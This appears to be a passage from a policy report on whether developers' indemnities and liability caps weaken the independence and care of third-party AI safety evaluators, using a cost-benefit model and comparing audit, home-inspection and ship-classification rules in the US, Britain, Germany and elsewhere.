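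Without a definition of independence, nobody can determine whether a clause impairs it. The SEC's Rule 2-01 covers financial interests, jobs, business relationships, other services and fees that depend on the result. AI developers and evaluators mostly settle such matters between themselves. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on an assessment's results resembles the SEC's restriction on contingent fees, but OpenAI wrote that promise itself and could presumably change it. Evaluators also have no general duty to report conflicts of interest to a body like an audit committee, and OpenAI's published confidentiality clause would prevent an evaluator from telling its readers about an indemnity.

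AI evaluation resembles auditing most closely in that other people rely on the results. A hospital that chooses a model partly because of a safety report is much like an investor reading audited accounts, since neither can repeat the work. But many of the people a dangerous model could harm will never have heard of the report. It is also harder to define an equivalent of the "reasonable investor" for AI evaluation, because a hospital's procurement team and a member of the public might disagree about which clauses make an evaluator seem biased.

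The biggest difference between financial audits and AI evaluations is probably that no regulator can reject an AI evaluator's report. If the SEC decides that an auditor isn't independent, the client's accounts no longer meet the legal requirements, and the auditor may lose the right to audit public companies. A developer whose evaluator had an indemnity could still publish the evaluation and release its model. The US government's framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary.

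Werntz's argument about motives doesn't depend on all of these features. It does assume that an auditor would be liable for negligence without the indemnity, which may not be true of an evaluator that owes no duty of care to the people its report misleads. Where an evaluator could be liable, the argument applies to its report much as it does to an audit. It also applies when the client provides false information. If a developer said it would release the model being tested, but planned to release one with weaker safeguards, an evaluator with an indemnity like Prager's might be less inclined to check the developer's statement.

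The rule offers much less guidance on testing harm, because examining a company's accounts doesn't normally endanger strangers.

Illinois may be the first place to face these questions directly, because its law will require independent audits. If the state interprets "independent" as the SEC does, an evaluator indemnified for its own negligence would not qualify, and a developer that hired it might not meet the audit requirement.

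## Does an indemnity cancel the deterrent effect of evaluator liability?

A full indemnity removes an evaluator's financial reason to avoid an expensive mistake. Testing doesn't necessarily become less careful, because the developer then bears the loss and may insist on careful work to protect itself. Whether it does depends largely on whether the developer wants to hear about dangers, can see how carefully the evaluator works, and could pay for the harm. If the evaluator has few assets, liability may provide little deterrence even without an indemnity.

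### A simple model

As an illustration, suppose an evaluator checks a model for dangerous capabilities. If it runs only its standard tests, there is a 10% chance that it misses a danger that later harms outsiders. Spending another $200,000 on extra test runs and on people to read the transcripts would cut that chance to 4%. Each miss causes $5 million of harm, and the evaluator is strictly liable, meaning the outsiders can recover the full amount from it however careful it was.

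The extra care reduces the evaluator's expected damages by 6% of $5 million, or $300,000. That is more than the care costs, so the evaluator takes it. In general, it takes the extra care if

c < d × R

where c is the cost of the care, d is the fall in the chance of a miss, and R is the evaluator's retained exposure, the loss it would still bear itself after indemnities, caps and insurance. R therefore has to be greater than c/d, which in this example is about $3.3 million.

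With a full indemnity, the evaluator pays the outsiders $5 million and collects $5 million from the developer. Its retained exposure is zero, so the extra care saves it nothing, and it has no financial reason to take even a $1,000 precaution.

Whether a partial indemnity preserves the incentive depends on its size. If the developer reimburses 30% of the loss, the evaluator still bears $3.5 million, and the extra tests save it $210,000, which is just enough to justify them. If the developer reimburses half, the saving falls to $150,000 and the evaluator skips the tests. A real evaluator could take many precautions with different costs, so each increase in the indemnity would make a few more of them unprofitable.

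Suppose that there is no indemnity, but a statute caps the evaluator's liability at its fee of $500,000. The extra care then saves the evaluator only $30,000, and the cap would have to be nearly seven times the fee to make the care worth taking. An indemnity for 90% of the loss would leave the evaluator with the same $500,000 at risk, but the outsiders would still receive the full $5 million. A statutory cap binds the outsiders, unlike a cap in a contract. They would be $4.5 million short unless they could recover the rest from the developer. The statutory cap also stays the same however large the loss is. If the loss were $50 million, the evaluator would have $5 million at risk under the 90% indemnity but still only $500,000 under the cap.

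The example so far assumes that the evaluator can pay $5 million. A judgment-proof evaluator with only $1 million would skip the extra tests with or without an indemnity, because the tests would save it at most $60,000, less than they cost. An indemnity would still remove its reason to take cheaper precautions, such as checking whether a test environment has an internet connection.

The model also includes only financial motives. An evaluator that exists to reduce the risks of AI might well spend the $200,000 anyway.

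### How a negligence rule changes the result

An outsider who sued an evaluator over a mistaken report would probably have to prove negligence. If a court considers the extra tests part of what any competent evaluator should do, an evaluator that runs them owes nothing, even if it misses the danger. Skipping them carries a 10% chance of owing $5 million. Running the tests now saves the evaluator $500,000 on average, and it will run them as long as it has at least $2 million at risk.

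*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993) recommends a negligence rule for employees, partly because they often can't pay for the harm they might cause and the chance to escape liability entirely gives them a stronger reason to be careful than the chance to reduce it.

The table shows how much the extra care saves the evaluator under each rule. This care costs $200,000, so the evaluator gains from taking it only where the saving is larger.

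| Protection | Evaluator's own loss from a $5 million claim | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer reimburses 30% | $3.5 million | $210,000 | $350,000 |
| Developer reimburses half | $2.5 million | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Statute caps liability at the fee | $500,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Full indemnity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
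| Full indemnity, except for negligence | Nothing if careful; $5 million if careless | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The last row shows that, under strict liability, an indemnity that excludes negligence gives the evaluator a stronger reason to be careful than no indemnity at all. Such an indemnity in effect replaces strict liability with a negligence rule. The developer pays if the evaluator ran the extra tests and still missed the danger, but the evaluator pays for everything if it skipped them.

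The negligence column assumes that a careless evaluator pays for every danger it misses, although proper tests would also have missed 40% of those dangers. If a court could identify the unavoidable misses and excuse the evaluator for them, the saving would fall to the figure for strict liability. But a court often could not identify them. Each miss has a 60% chance of having been avoidable, so outsiders might be able to show every time that carelessness was the more likely cause.

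The other, more serious complication is that a court might not think a competent evaluator had to run the extra tests. An evaluator that skipped them would then not be negligent, so negligence liability would give it no reason to run them, and an indemnity that excluded negligence would cover the resulting loss. This could happen fairly often because AI evaluation has few settled standards. Courts can also make the opposite mistake and blame an evaluator that did everything properly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that fear of such mistakes can lead people to take excessive care or avoid worthwhile work.

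### Why the developer might pay for careful testing

Suppose the developer gives a full indemnity and can afford to honour it. The developer then expects to lose $500,000 if the evaluator runs only the standard tests, and $200,000 if the evaluator also runs the extra ones. The extra tests cost $200,000, so the developer would gain by paying for them. Without an indemnity, the evaluator would have charged $200,000 for the extra tests and another $200,000 for the claims it still expected to face. In both cases the developer expects to pay $400,000 on top of the cost of the standard tests, and gets the same work.

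The best argument against worrying about indemnities comes from what Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, calls the "Coasian question", after the economist Ronald Coase: why does it matter whom the law makes liable if the parties can reallocate the liability by agreement? Kraakman reviews research on companies and the people who act for them, and concludes that it matters little if both sides could pay the damages and can negotiate cheaply.

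Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, worked out what this conclusion requires. In their model, the damage from an accident depends on the care taken by an employee who manages environmental risks, and on a decision by the firm, such as how much to produce. The government can fine either of them. If it fines the firm, the firm pays the employee less for careless work. If it fines the employee, the employee demands higher pay from a firm that takes bigger risks. A fine equal to the damage leads both of them to make the efficient choice, whichever one has to pay it, provided that:

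- the firm can observe the employee's care, or can tie pay to the fines it incurs;
- pay also varies with the firm's performance, so that the firm bears the cost of its own risky decisions;
- the firm can adjust pay by a large enough amount;
- the fine is the right size;
- both have enough assets to pay it.

In an AI test, the developer is like the firm, the evaluator is like the employee, and the evaluator's fee is like the employee's pay. The developer's own decision might be how widely to release the model.

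Segerson and Tietenberg then consider less flexible pay. If pay can't depend on the employee's care, a fine on the firm alone no longer works, but a fine on the employee does. By analogy, an indemnity does harm when the developer can't reward careful testing. If pay can depend on the employee's care but not on the firm's decisions, a fine on the firm works, but a fine on the employee alone doesn't. For example, if an evaluator agrees to a fixed fee and the developer later decides on a much wider release than planned, an indemnity would be useful because it would make the developer pay for the extra risk it had created.

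If pay can reflect neither the employee's care nor the firm's decisions, both the employee and the firm have to face a penalty. An indemnity can't penalize both, because it only moves a single loss from one party to the other. Some of the penalty would have to come from another source, such as a separate fine.

Indemnities also have a benefit that these calculations leave out, which is to shift risk to the party better able to bear it. A $5 million claim might ruin an evaluator but hardly affect a large developer. Polinsky and Shavell would let firms indemnify their employees for this reason, as long as the firm's and the employee's liabilities add up to the harm. The firm would then weigh the benefit of protecting its employees against the harm from making them less careful, because both would fall on the firm.

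Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, are even more favourable to indemnities. They built the first formal model of companies that indemnify employees against penalties for corporate crime, and found few circumstances in which a government should ban the practice. Courts sometimes convict innocent firms, and a ban would leave those firms' employees to bear undeserved penalties. In most cases, the government could deter crime more efficiently by penalising only the firm. A ban would be similarly unfair to a careful evaluator that a court wrongly found negligent.

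But Mullin and Snyder assume that the firm has unlimited assets and can tell from its profits whether the employee committed the crime. A developer can't tell from its profits whether an evaluator read the transcripts properly, at least until something goes wrong. *Legal Hazard*, an article in a University of California, Davis law journal, is more critical of the same practices, arguing that indemnities, insurance and the advance payment of executives' legal fees have weakened companies' internal controls.

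Mullin and Snyder support banning indemnities in one situation that could apply to evaluators. Prosecutors may offer an employee a smaller fine in return for evidence against the firm. The firm can defeat this offer by promising to pay the employee's fine in full, since the employee then gains nothing by cooperating. An evaluator may hold transcripts or emails showing that a developer knew about a danger. If the developer had agreed to pay all of the evaluator's penalties and damages, a regulator would have less to offer the evaluator for its help.

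### When the developer prefers not to know

The argument that the developer will pay for careful testing holds only if the developer wants dangers found, and it may not. Suppose each danger the evaluator caught would save the developer $5 million in damages, but the unfavourable report would lose it $8 million in sales, mostly to its rivals. The extra tests would then leave the developer $180,000 worse off on average, even if somebody else paid for them.

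An indemnity probably does the most damage when the evaluator hopes for another contract and so may be inclined to please the developer. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they are supposed to monitor as a well-recognised flaw of relying on them. The evaluator's $5 million exposure gives it some reason to resist, but a full indemnity removes that reason by letting it please the developer without risking its own money.

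A developer may avoid thorough testing even if it would rather not release a dangerous model. Kraakman describes a problem that the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified in 1994. A company that looks harder for wrongdoing prevents some of it, but may also produce evidence that others can use against the company. It may therefore look less hard than it should, or not at all. If a developer commissions a thorough evaluation, reads about a possible danger in the report and releases the model anyway, future claimants can use that report against it.

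### When the developer cannot see the care

Even a developer that wants careful testing may struggle to get it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an employee who can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by spending $2,000 on care. The firm is liable for the whole loss and wants the employee to be careful, but the most it can do after an accident is withhold a wage of about $32,000. The employee would expect to earn $30,000 after paying for care and about $31,000 without it, so the employee takes no care. The state can change this by fining the employee $100,000 for an accident. The firm must then pay higher wages to make up for the risk of the fine, but it still prefers this arrangement because it saves much more on accidents.

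An AI developer could face the same difficulty. If it learned only years later that the evaluator had missed a danger, and could only reclaim the $500,000 fee, the extra tests would save the evaluator just $30,000. To make the tests worthwhile for the evaluator, the developer would need to threaten a penalty of about $3.3 million, or offer a bonus of the same size for a report that turned out to be right. A developer in this position would do better to let the evaluator bear some of the loss. If it offers a full indemnity anyway, it may have another way to check the work, it may not care much how careful the evaluator is, or it may have found that no evaluator would take the job without one.

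Some kinds of care are easy to check. The contract can specify the number of test runs, and the developer can read the logs or hire a second evaluator to repeat part of the work. It is much harder to tell whether someone thought properly about a strange transcript. Kraakman cites a warning by the legal scholar Alan Sykes that when a company can't monitor the people who act for it, making the company liable may reduce safety, because those people then expect to pay less for their own negligence.

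To replace the incentive that an indemnity removes, the developer has to watch the evaluator closely and reward it for the right kind of work. But the more it does this, the less reason outsiders have to treat the evaluator's report as an independent opinion. Employers don't have this problem with their employees, so the economic models probably make indemnities look better than they would be for evaluators.

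### When nobody pays for the whole harm

Polinsky and Shavell's defence of indemnities depends on the two parties' liabilities adding up to the full harm. In AI testing they may add up to much less. Suppose a missed danger causes $50 million of harm, but a court makes the evaluator pay only $5 million and the developer is not itself liable. With an indemnity, the developer pays the $5 million. Extra care that reduced the chance of such a miss from 10% to 4% would prevent $3 million of expected harm, but the developer would willingly spend only $300,000 on it, because that is all it would expect to save.

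The evaluator would spend no more than $300,000 even without the indemnity, so the indemnity doesn't cause this gap. An indemnity could even help, because a developer with no liability of its own would otherwise lose nothing when a test missed a danger. With the indemnity, it could lose $5 million.

The gap also grows if nobody traces the harm to the model. If outsiders could trace it in only one case in four, the extra care in the original example would save $75,000, whoever had to pay. Segerson and Tietenberg propose dividing the penalty by the chance of imposing it, so a $5 million harm would need a $20 million penalty, which few evaluators could pay.

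Larger penalties for developers may not make up for poor detection. Huang points out in a University of Chicago dissertation that a gatekeeper usually gets into trouble only when its client is caught. So if the authorities raise penalties but catch fewer wrongdoers, a gatekeeper whose job is to stop wrongdoing may do less to stop it.

### When the loss bankrupts the developer

An indemnity protects the evaluator only up to the amount the developer can pay, and the largest losses are the most likely to exceed that amount. Suppose a missed danger would cause a catastrophe costing $10 billion, and $200,000 of extra care by the evaluator reduces the chance of this from 0.1% to 0.04%, preventing $6 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the developer has $500 million and the evaluator has $1 million.

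After the catastrophe, the outsiders would take everything the evaluator had. The evaluator could claim the money back under its indemnity, but the developer would be bankrupt and its creditors would receive at most about five cents on the dollar, so the evaluator might recover $50,000. It would therefore bear most of its loss despite the indemnity, but it could lose only its own small assets. The extra care would save it about $570 with the indemnity and $600 without it. The evaluator would not spend $200,000 to save either amount, so a ban on indemnities would make almost no difference.

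The developer has more to lose. These tests would save it up to $300,000, so it might still pay for them. It would have no financial reason to pay $1 million for equally effective tests, even though their benefit to everyone else would far exceed that cost.

Kraakman notes that the law sometimes tries to compensate for companies that can't pay. It may prohibit a company from indemnifying its managers for their own misconduct, or extend liability to outside directors and accountants. Kraakman's 1984 articles described this as a gatekeeper strategy. The strategy may work well with a director who could lose a large personal fortune, or with a big accounting firm. But an evaluator with $1 million adds very little to the $500 million the developer already stands to lose.

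The developer can also arrange to have fewer assets. Segerson and Tietenberg cite evidence that American companies set up underfunded subsidiaries to keep environmental risks away from the parent company. If a subsidiary with little money signed the testing contract, its indemnity could become worthless long before the parent ran into difficulty. An evaluator should therefore check which company is giving the indemnity.

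### Higher fees and insurance

If a regulator banned indemnities, developers could still pay for evaluators' mistakes in other ways, most simply through a higher fee. An evaluator without an indemnity would expect $200,000 of claims even after taking extra care, and would add that amount to its price.

A higher fee has a different effect from an indemnity as long as the parties fix it in advance. The evaluator keeps the extra $200,000 whatever happens and loses $5 million if it misses a danger, so it still saves $300,000 by being careful. But a developer could promise to raise the fee after a claim, or offer the evaluator a generous consulting contract then. If the extra payment matched the loss, it would have the same effect as an indemnity.

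Higher fees may also change who buys the tests. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeepers who face more liability charge more, which may drive away honest clients while those planning misconduct stay. A developer with something to hide may gain more from a favourable report, and so be willing to pay more for it. Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, so the overall effect could go either way. The risk of losing honest clients seems greater in AI testing than in financial auditing, because most developers can skip testing. They may also be able to find a more lenient evaluator. Kraakman thinks that gatekeeping's success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers.

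Insurance can reproduce an indemnity more closely. If a policy covers the whole $5 million, the evaluator has nothing at risk, and its incentive to be careful depends mainly on who pays the premium. Before the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $500,000 for an evaluator that ran only the standard tests and $200,000 for one that also ran the extra tests. If the evaluator pays and the insurer can tell which tests were run, running the extra tests saves the evaluator $300,000, the same as with no insurance. If the developer pays, the developer gets the discount, and the evaluator has no more reason to be careful than under a full indemnity.

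Often the insurer won't be able to tell which evaluators take extra care and will charge everyone a similar premium. It could instead make the evaluator pay the first part of any claim (the excess). To keep the extra care worthwhile, the excess would have to be about $3.3 million under strict liability or $2 million under negligence, which many evaluators could not afford.

One advantage of developer-paid insurance over an indemnity is that the insurer can still pay, up to the policy's limit, if the developer goes bankrupt. A rule that banned indemnities but not developer-paid insurance might therefore improve outsiders' chances of being paid without making evaluators more careful.

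### What else could make evaluators careful?

An evaluator with a full indemnity can still lose its reputation. For this loss alone to justify the extra care, it would also have to cost the evaluator about $3.3 million. An evaluator that expected a missed danger to cost it $700,000 in profit each year for five years would be just above that level, with a total loss of $3.5 million before discounting. If the public learned about only half of its misses, the loss from each public miss would have to be twice as large.

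Reputation is a better substitute for liability when the people who rely on an evaluator's reports also help to choose the evaluator. Governments and insurers may stop trusting an evaluator that misses dangers, but a developer that wants favourable reports may be more reluctant to hire one that finds too many.

A regulator could accredit evaluators and withdraw accreditation from careless ones. This would deter even an evaluator with no money, because it would still lose its future income. But a threat to close the whole organisation may be too severe. Hamdani and Klement, in an article on corporate criminal liability, discuss the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction. They argue that very harsh penalties for a professional firm may weaken its internal monitoring, and that civil fines can sometimes deter better. An evaluator's staff might keep quiet about a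 colleague's mistake if reporting it could put them all out of work. A short suspension might avoid this problem.

One advantage of fines is that courts are often reluctant to let someone else pay them. But a fine that applied only after a missed danger would have the same weakness as damages, because it would need to be about $3.3 million, or $2 million if it applied only to careless evaluators. The Illinois penalty for a first false statement would be too small and probably wouldn't apply to an evaluator that was merely careless.

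A regulator could achieve more by checking the evaluators' work. If it inspected half of all evaluations and could tell when an evaluator had skipped the extra tests, any fine above $400,000 would make skipping them unprofitable. That is less than the evaluator's fee, so a small organisation could probably pay it. The regulator could also fine evaluators without waiting for a catastrophe. However, it would need to know in advance which tests a careful evaluator should run and ensure that developers didn't reimburse the fines.

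Another option is to reward evaluators for finding dangers. Cunningham (2007) cites work on paying rewards to effective gatekeepers in financial markets, including outside directors and lawyers. Rewards could work on an evaluator that has nothing to lose. In the model, a payment of about $3.3 million for each danger found would make the extra tests worthwhile. A developer that didn't want bad news would be unlikely to offer this, so the money would have to come from a government or insurers. They would need to confirm the findings, because an evaluator paid millions for each danger would be tempted to exaggerate.

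## What happened in other professions that allowed, limited or banned such clauses?

Regulators have restricted these clauses in several inspection professions, but they disagree about which ones to forbid. US bank regulators reject almost any limit on an auditor's liability, Britain lets shareholders approve a cap, and Germany sets a cap by law. Several studies suggest that auditors warn about their clients less often when they have less to fear from lawsuits. The main study of the clauses themselves found no sign that they made financial reports worse, but most of the clauses it covered were probably mild.

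### American banks and insurers

In February 2006, five federal agencies told the banks, savings associations and credit unions they supervise to stop limiting their auditors' liability. The *Interagency Advisory on the Unsafe and Unsound Use of Limitation of Liability* (2006), published in the Federal Register, describes three kinds of promise as unsafe: indemnities against outsiders' claims, releases from the bank's own claims, and other limits on what the bank could recover. The SEC staff's 2004 answer covers indemnities and releases but doesn't mention caps. The advisory also covers privately held banks and audits that no law required, so a small credit union that chose to be audited couldn't agree to these terms either.

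They gave eight examples of clauses they had seen in banks' contracts. One limited damages to the fees paid. Another excluded incidental and consequential loss, much like the standard exclusion in technology contracts. A third limited the auditor's liability to losses that occurred during the period it had audited. Auditors usually report after that period ends, and nobody can rely on a report before it exists, so this clause might have excluded every claim. A fourth stopped the bank from transferring its claims, which could have protected the auditor if the bank failed and a receiver wanted to sue.

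The agencies received 44 comment letters on their draft. Most banks supported it, and some commenters said that the clauses came from the audit firms. Most auditors who commented opposed it. They argued that the clauses were an ordinary way to share risk, and that without them fees would rise and some banks would stop commissioning voluntary audits. Many commenters also worried that fewer firms would be willing to audit banks. The agencies replied that most of the contracts they had reviewed contained no such clauses. That is a good reason to doubt that auditors would leave, but it doesn't show that the clauses did any harm.

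The agencies had little evidence of harm. Commenters asked for examples of banks that had lost money because of a clause, and the agencies gave none. They answered that it is inherently hard to show how a contract term affects an auditor's state of mind and, in turn, the quality of the audit, and that they could not wait for proof. They also thought an auditor might become less thorough without meaning to, a concern similar to the SEC's about biases that nobody can prove.

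They did let a bank agree to settle disputes with its auditor by arbitration and not to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer and go beyond the victim's actual loss. Neither term stops the bank from recovering what it lost. But a bank still couldn't indemnify its auditor against punitive damages that a court awarded to an outsider.

The advisory did not get rid of the clauses. Grier (2022), in *Limited Liability Provisions in Audit Engagement Letters*, reports that Federal Reserve examiners had recently seen more of them, even though the rules had become stricter since 2006. A Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation regulation makes the audit committees of the banks it covers responsible for keeping the clauses out, and the accountants' own ethics code bars members from auditing a regulated bank under such terms. The examiners noticed the increase because they can read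 the banks' contracts, and no agency appears to read AI testing contracts routinely.

The national association of state insurance regulators publishes a model audit rule for states to adopt. Under it, a state's insurance commissioner won't recognise an accountant as qualified to audit an insurer if an agreement indemnifies the accountant or releases them from liability for that audit. It is less clear whether this covers a cap on liability, which is arguably a partial release. The rule allows arbitration, but if the insurer becomes insolvent, whoever takes it over can choose to go to court instead.

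### The 2006 argument over caps and disclosure

A similar argument arose over audits of public companies outside banking. Posner (2006), in *Disclosure of limitations in auditor engagement letters*, describes a meeting of the PCAOB's advisory group where members largely agreed that indemnities broke the SEC's rules but disagreed about other limits on liability. Some feared that audit committees did not know what they had signed.

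The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, urged the SEC to make companies disclose any term that limited their auditor's liability, according to *More on Auditor Engagement Letters and Limits on Liability* (2006). Some companies were already disclosing such terms. The computer maker Sun, for example, told its shareholders that its agreement with Ernst & Young required alternative dispute resolution and excluded punitive damages.

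By June, more companies were disclosing such terms. Almost all were clients of EY or KPMG, and most of the terms either barred punitive damages or required alternative dispute resolution, according to Posner's *WSJ article re increase in reporting of caps on auditor liability* (2006). EY had recently stopped including punitive damage waivers in its US contracts. The publicity may have influenced that decision, but regulators were also pressing the firm.

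Sjostrom (2006), in *Risk Allocation Provisions and Auditor Independence*, thought the concern was exaggerated, because sophisticated parties routinely limit liability and the terms in the news were not true caps. The public companies' terms do seem not to have been true caps, since an auditor exempt from punitive damages still has to pay for the harm it caused. But the bank regulators had found contracts that limited damages to the audit fee, so stronger clauses were also in use. The sophistication of the signatories matters less, because investors rely on an audit without being party to the contract.

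### Britain's shareholder-approved caps

British law used to prohibit any contractual limit on an auditor's liability to its client. The *Companies Act 2006* keeps most of that ban. Section 532 voids any term that exempts an auditor from liability for negligence or breach of duty towards the company in an audit, and any indemnity from the company against that liability. It also voids partial or indirect protection, and indemnities given by the company's subsidiaries.

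Section 533 makes an exception that lets a company repay an auditor's legal costs after a successful defence. The exception doesn't seem to apply if the auditor settles, because it requires a judgment or acquittal in the auditor's favour, or a court's decision to excuse honest and reasonable conduct. Prager Metis's American clients had promised to cover settlements and adverse judgments too.

Sections 534 to 538 contain the larger exception. Since 6 April 2008, an auditor and a company have been able to sign a "liability limitation agreement", as CMS Law-Now's *Auditors' liability limitation agreements* (2008) explains. The agreement has to meet several conditions:

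- It covers the audit of one specified financial year.
- The shareholders approve it, although those of a private company can waive the need for approval.
- The company makes whatever disclosure the government's regulations require, for example in its annual accounts.
- The limit is no lower than what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, given the auditor's duties and professional standards.

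If the limit on an auditor's liability is too low, a court raises it to a fair level instead of striking it out, so an auditor risks little by asking for a very low limit. Suppose an auditor's negligence costs a company £10 million, their agreement limits liability to £1 million, and a court thinks £4 million would be fair. The auditor pays £4 million. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, an unreasonable limit would normally fail completely and the auditor would pay the full £10 million.

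Auditors had wanted the change mainly because a defendant who is only slightly to blame may have to pay everyone's share. *Auditors liability conundrum* (2008), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the example of a fraud for which a court finds an employee 80% responsible, a software company 10% and the auditor 10%. If the employee has no money and the software company has closed, the auditor pays the whole loss. ICAEW wanted auditors to pay only their own share. A committee of Britain's largest investors was willing to consider that but rejected limiting liability to a fixed sum.

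In practice, hardly any large company agreed to either. The Competition Commission's *Liability, insurance and settlements*, a working paper from its audit market inquiry, reports that none of the four largest firms had such an agreement for the statutory audit of any company in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies. PwC had stopped asking for them. BDO, a smaller firm, had limited its liability in exceptional cases, and Grant Thornton had done so with some private companies. *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance*, a policy paper from BEIS, the UK's business department, reports that a later independent review for the government found very few agreements, if any.

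The SEC was partly responsible, because it told the British government that it would not accept these agreements for companies registered in the US, even if they only limited auditors' liability to their own share of the blame. Accountancy Age's *Limited liability agreements blocked by US* quotes a PwC partner as saying the door had been "slammed shut". The decision ruled out agreements with about half of the FTSE 100, according to Accountancy Age's *Government under pressure to resurrect limited liability deals*.

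But the SEC's decision can't fully explain why the other half of the FTSE 100, and the many smaller companies in the FTSE 350, did not sign. In Accountancy Age's *Testing the water* (2009), a lawyer reported that auditors struggled to convince directors that an agreement would benefit their company. EY and Deloitte told the Competition Commission that the need for shareholder approval was an obstacle, and another firm, Baker Tilly, said it would not ask for a limit when its competitors offered unlimited liability. The UK Government's *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2022) adds that audit firms expected asking for a limit to count against them when they bid for work. Some companies thought directors might breach their duties by agreeing, although the accountants' institute had obtained a legal opinion to the contrary. The government decided not to change the law because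 it feared that less liability would make auditors less accountable and that more would make them too cautious.

The British rules apply only to the audit of a company's accounts. BEIS wanted companies and auditors to remain free to agree their own liability terms for other kinds of assurance. KPMG told the Competition Commission that its standard contract limited its liability for certain ancillary services, such as work on a company's governance statements, but not for the audit itself. The ban would not cover a British evaluator's report on a developer's safety practices, even if the same firm also audits the developer's accounts.

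### Germany's statutory caps

In 2008 the European Commission recommended that EU countries limit the liability of listed companies' auditors, mainly so that more firms would compete for the work. It let each country choose the method, and mentioned caps, proportionate liability and limits set by contract. According to ICAEW, the recommendation said that the limits should not protect intentional misconduct, should also apply to third parties, and should preserve a right to fair compensation. France, by contrast, did not let auditors limit their liability.

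Germany already had caps in its Commercial Code. In 2020 the payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably didn't exist, after EY had approved its accounts for years. The cap for a listed company's auditor was then €4 million unless the auditor had acted intentionally, or about 0.2% of the missing money. Parliament raised the caps in 2021:

| Company audited | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence | Intentional breach |
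|---|---|---|---|
| Company with securities on a regulated market | €16 million | No cap | No cap |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million | No cap |
| Other companies | €1.5 million | €12 million | No cap |

The Code also prevents the auditor and its client from agreeing a lower limit, so an auditor can't persuade a large client to accept a cap equal to the fee. Because the cap is fixed, a small audit firm knows in advance the most it could owe its client for an ordinary mistake, which makes insurance easier to buy. Capped liability deters carelessness less as the possible loss grows. The reform partly addresses this by removing the cap for gross negligence in audits of listed companies, where the largest losses are likely.

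Some Australian states have linked the liability cap to the fee instead. ICAEW reports that in 2008 New South Wales limited liability for substantial audits to ten times the fee, up to A$20 million. An auditor charging A$500,000 would owe at most A$5 million. This keeps small jobs affordable, but the fee may be a poor guide to the possible harm, since a cheap AI evaluation can cover a model that millions of people use.

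### Home inspectors

Home inspectors examine houses for defects, usually for a prospective buyer. Their contracts often limit their liability to the inspection fee, which may be a few hundred dollars, even though a missed defect can cost tens of thousands.

California's Business and Professions Code requires home inspectors to use the care of a reasonably prudent inspector. It invalidates any contract term that waives this duty or limits liability to the cost of the inspection report. A literal reading might allow a cap of ten times that cost. Wisconsin's statute is stricter and prohibits any term that disclaims an inspector's liability, or limits the damages, for failing to meet the state's standards of practice.

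New Jersey's courts reached a similar result. In *Lucier v. Williams* (2004), the buyers of a house alleged that their inspector had missed a faulty roof that would cost $8,000 to $10,000 to repair. The contract capped the inspector's liability at $500 or half his $385 fee, whichever was lower, which came to $192.50. The appeal court refused to enforce the cap. It thought that the cap removed almost all of the inspector's responsibility for negligence, and that the buyers had no real chance to bargain. New Jersey also required inspectors to carry insurance, which would have been little use to buyers if the contract could keep them from claiming on it.

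These rules protect the house buyer because the buyer signs the contract, pays for the report, relies on it and bears the loss if it is wrong. An AI developer commissioning an evaluation is much better able to protect itself. A hospital that hires an evaluator to check a model it wants to buy could be in much the same position as the house buyer.

### Ship classification societies

Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, while insurers, cargo owners and ports rely on the certificate. Governments also authorise societies to carry out official safety inspections. This arrangement resembles AI evaluation more closely than home inspection does.

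American courts have been reluctant to make classification societies pay for shipowners' losses. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a cruise ship hit a rock off the Canadian coast and sank shortly after the society certified it. The owner sued for $264 million, but a federal appeal court ruled for the society. It held that the certificate did not guarantee the ship's soundness to the owner, because the owner remained responsible for the ship's condition. The society had charged $85,000, and the court took the large gap between the fee and the claim as strong evidence that the parties never intended the society to bear such a loss. Bahamian law also made the society immune from liability for certificates it issued on behalf of the Bahamas.

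Outsiders have had mixed success in suing these societies. In *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), another federal appeal court let the buyer of a ship recover damages from a society that had carelessly certified it, because the society knew that this particular buyer would rely on the certificate. Spain lost its suit against the American Bureau of Shipping over the tanker *Prestige*, which broke up in 2002 and polluted the Spanish coast. An appeal court held in 2012 that Spain had not produced enough evidence that the society was reckless. A contract cap would not have limited either claim, because neither the buyer nor Spain was a client of the society it sued.

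A 2009 EU directive covers cases where a classification society inspects ships for a government and the government has to pay for an accident. If the society acted wilfully or with gross negligence, the government must be able to recover the full amount for which the society was responsible. For ordinary negligence, the contract may cap the society's payment, but the cap can't be below €4 million for death and injury or €2 million for property damage. Germany's code, by contrast, sets a maximum for an auditor's liability. The directive doesn't govern what the society owes a shipowner under a private contract.

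### What happens to a forbidden clause

The regimes also differ in what follows if the parties agree to a forbidden term anyway.

| Regime | Terms still allowed | Consequence of a forbidden term |
|---|---|---|
| US bank audits | Punitive damage waivers and arbitration | Regulators may act against the bank |
| US insurer audits under the model rule | Arbitration, unless the insurer fails and its successor objects | The commissioner won't recognise the auditor |
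| British company audits | Shareholder-approved limits and the costs of a successful defence | The term is void, or a court raises the limit |
| German company audits | The statutory cap | The auditor stays liable up to the statutory cap |
| California home inspections | Perhaps a cap well above the fee | The term is invalid |

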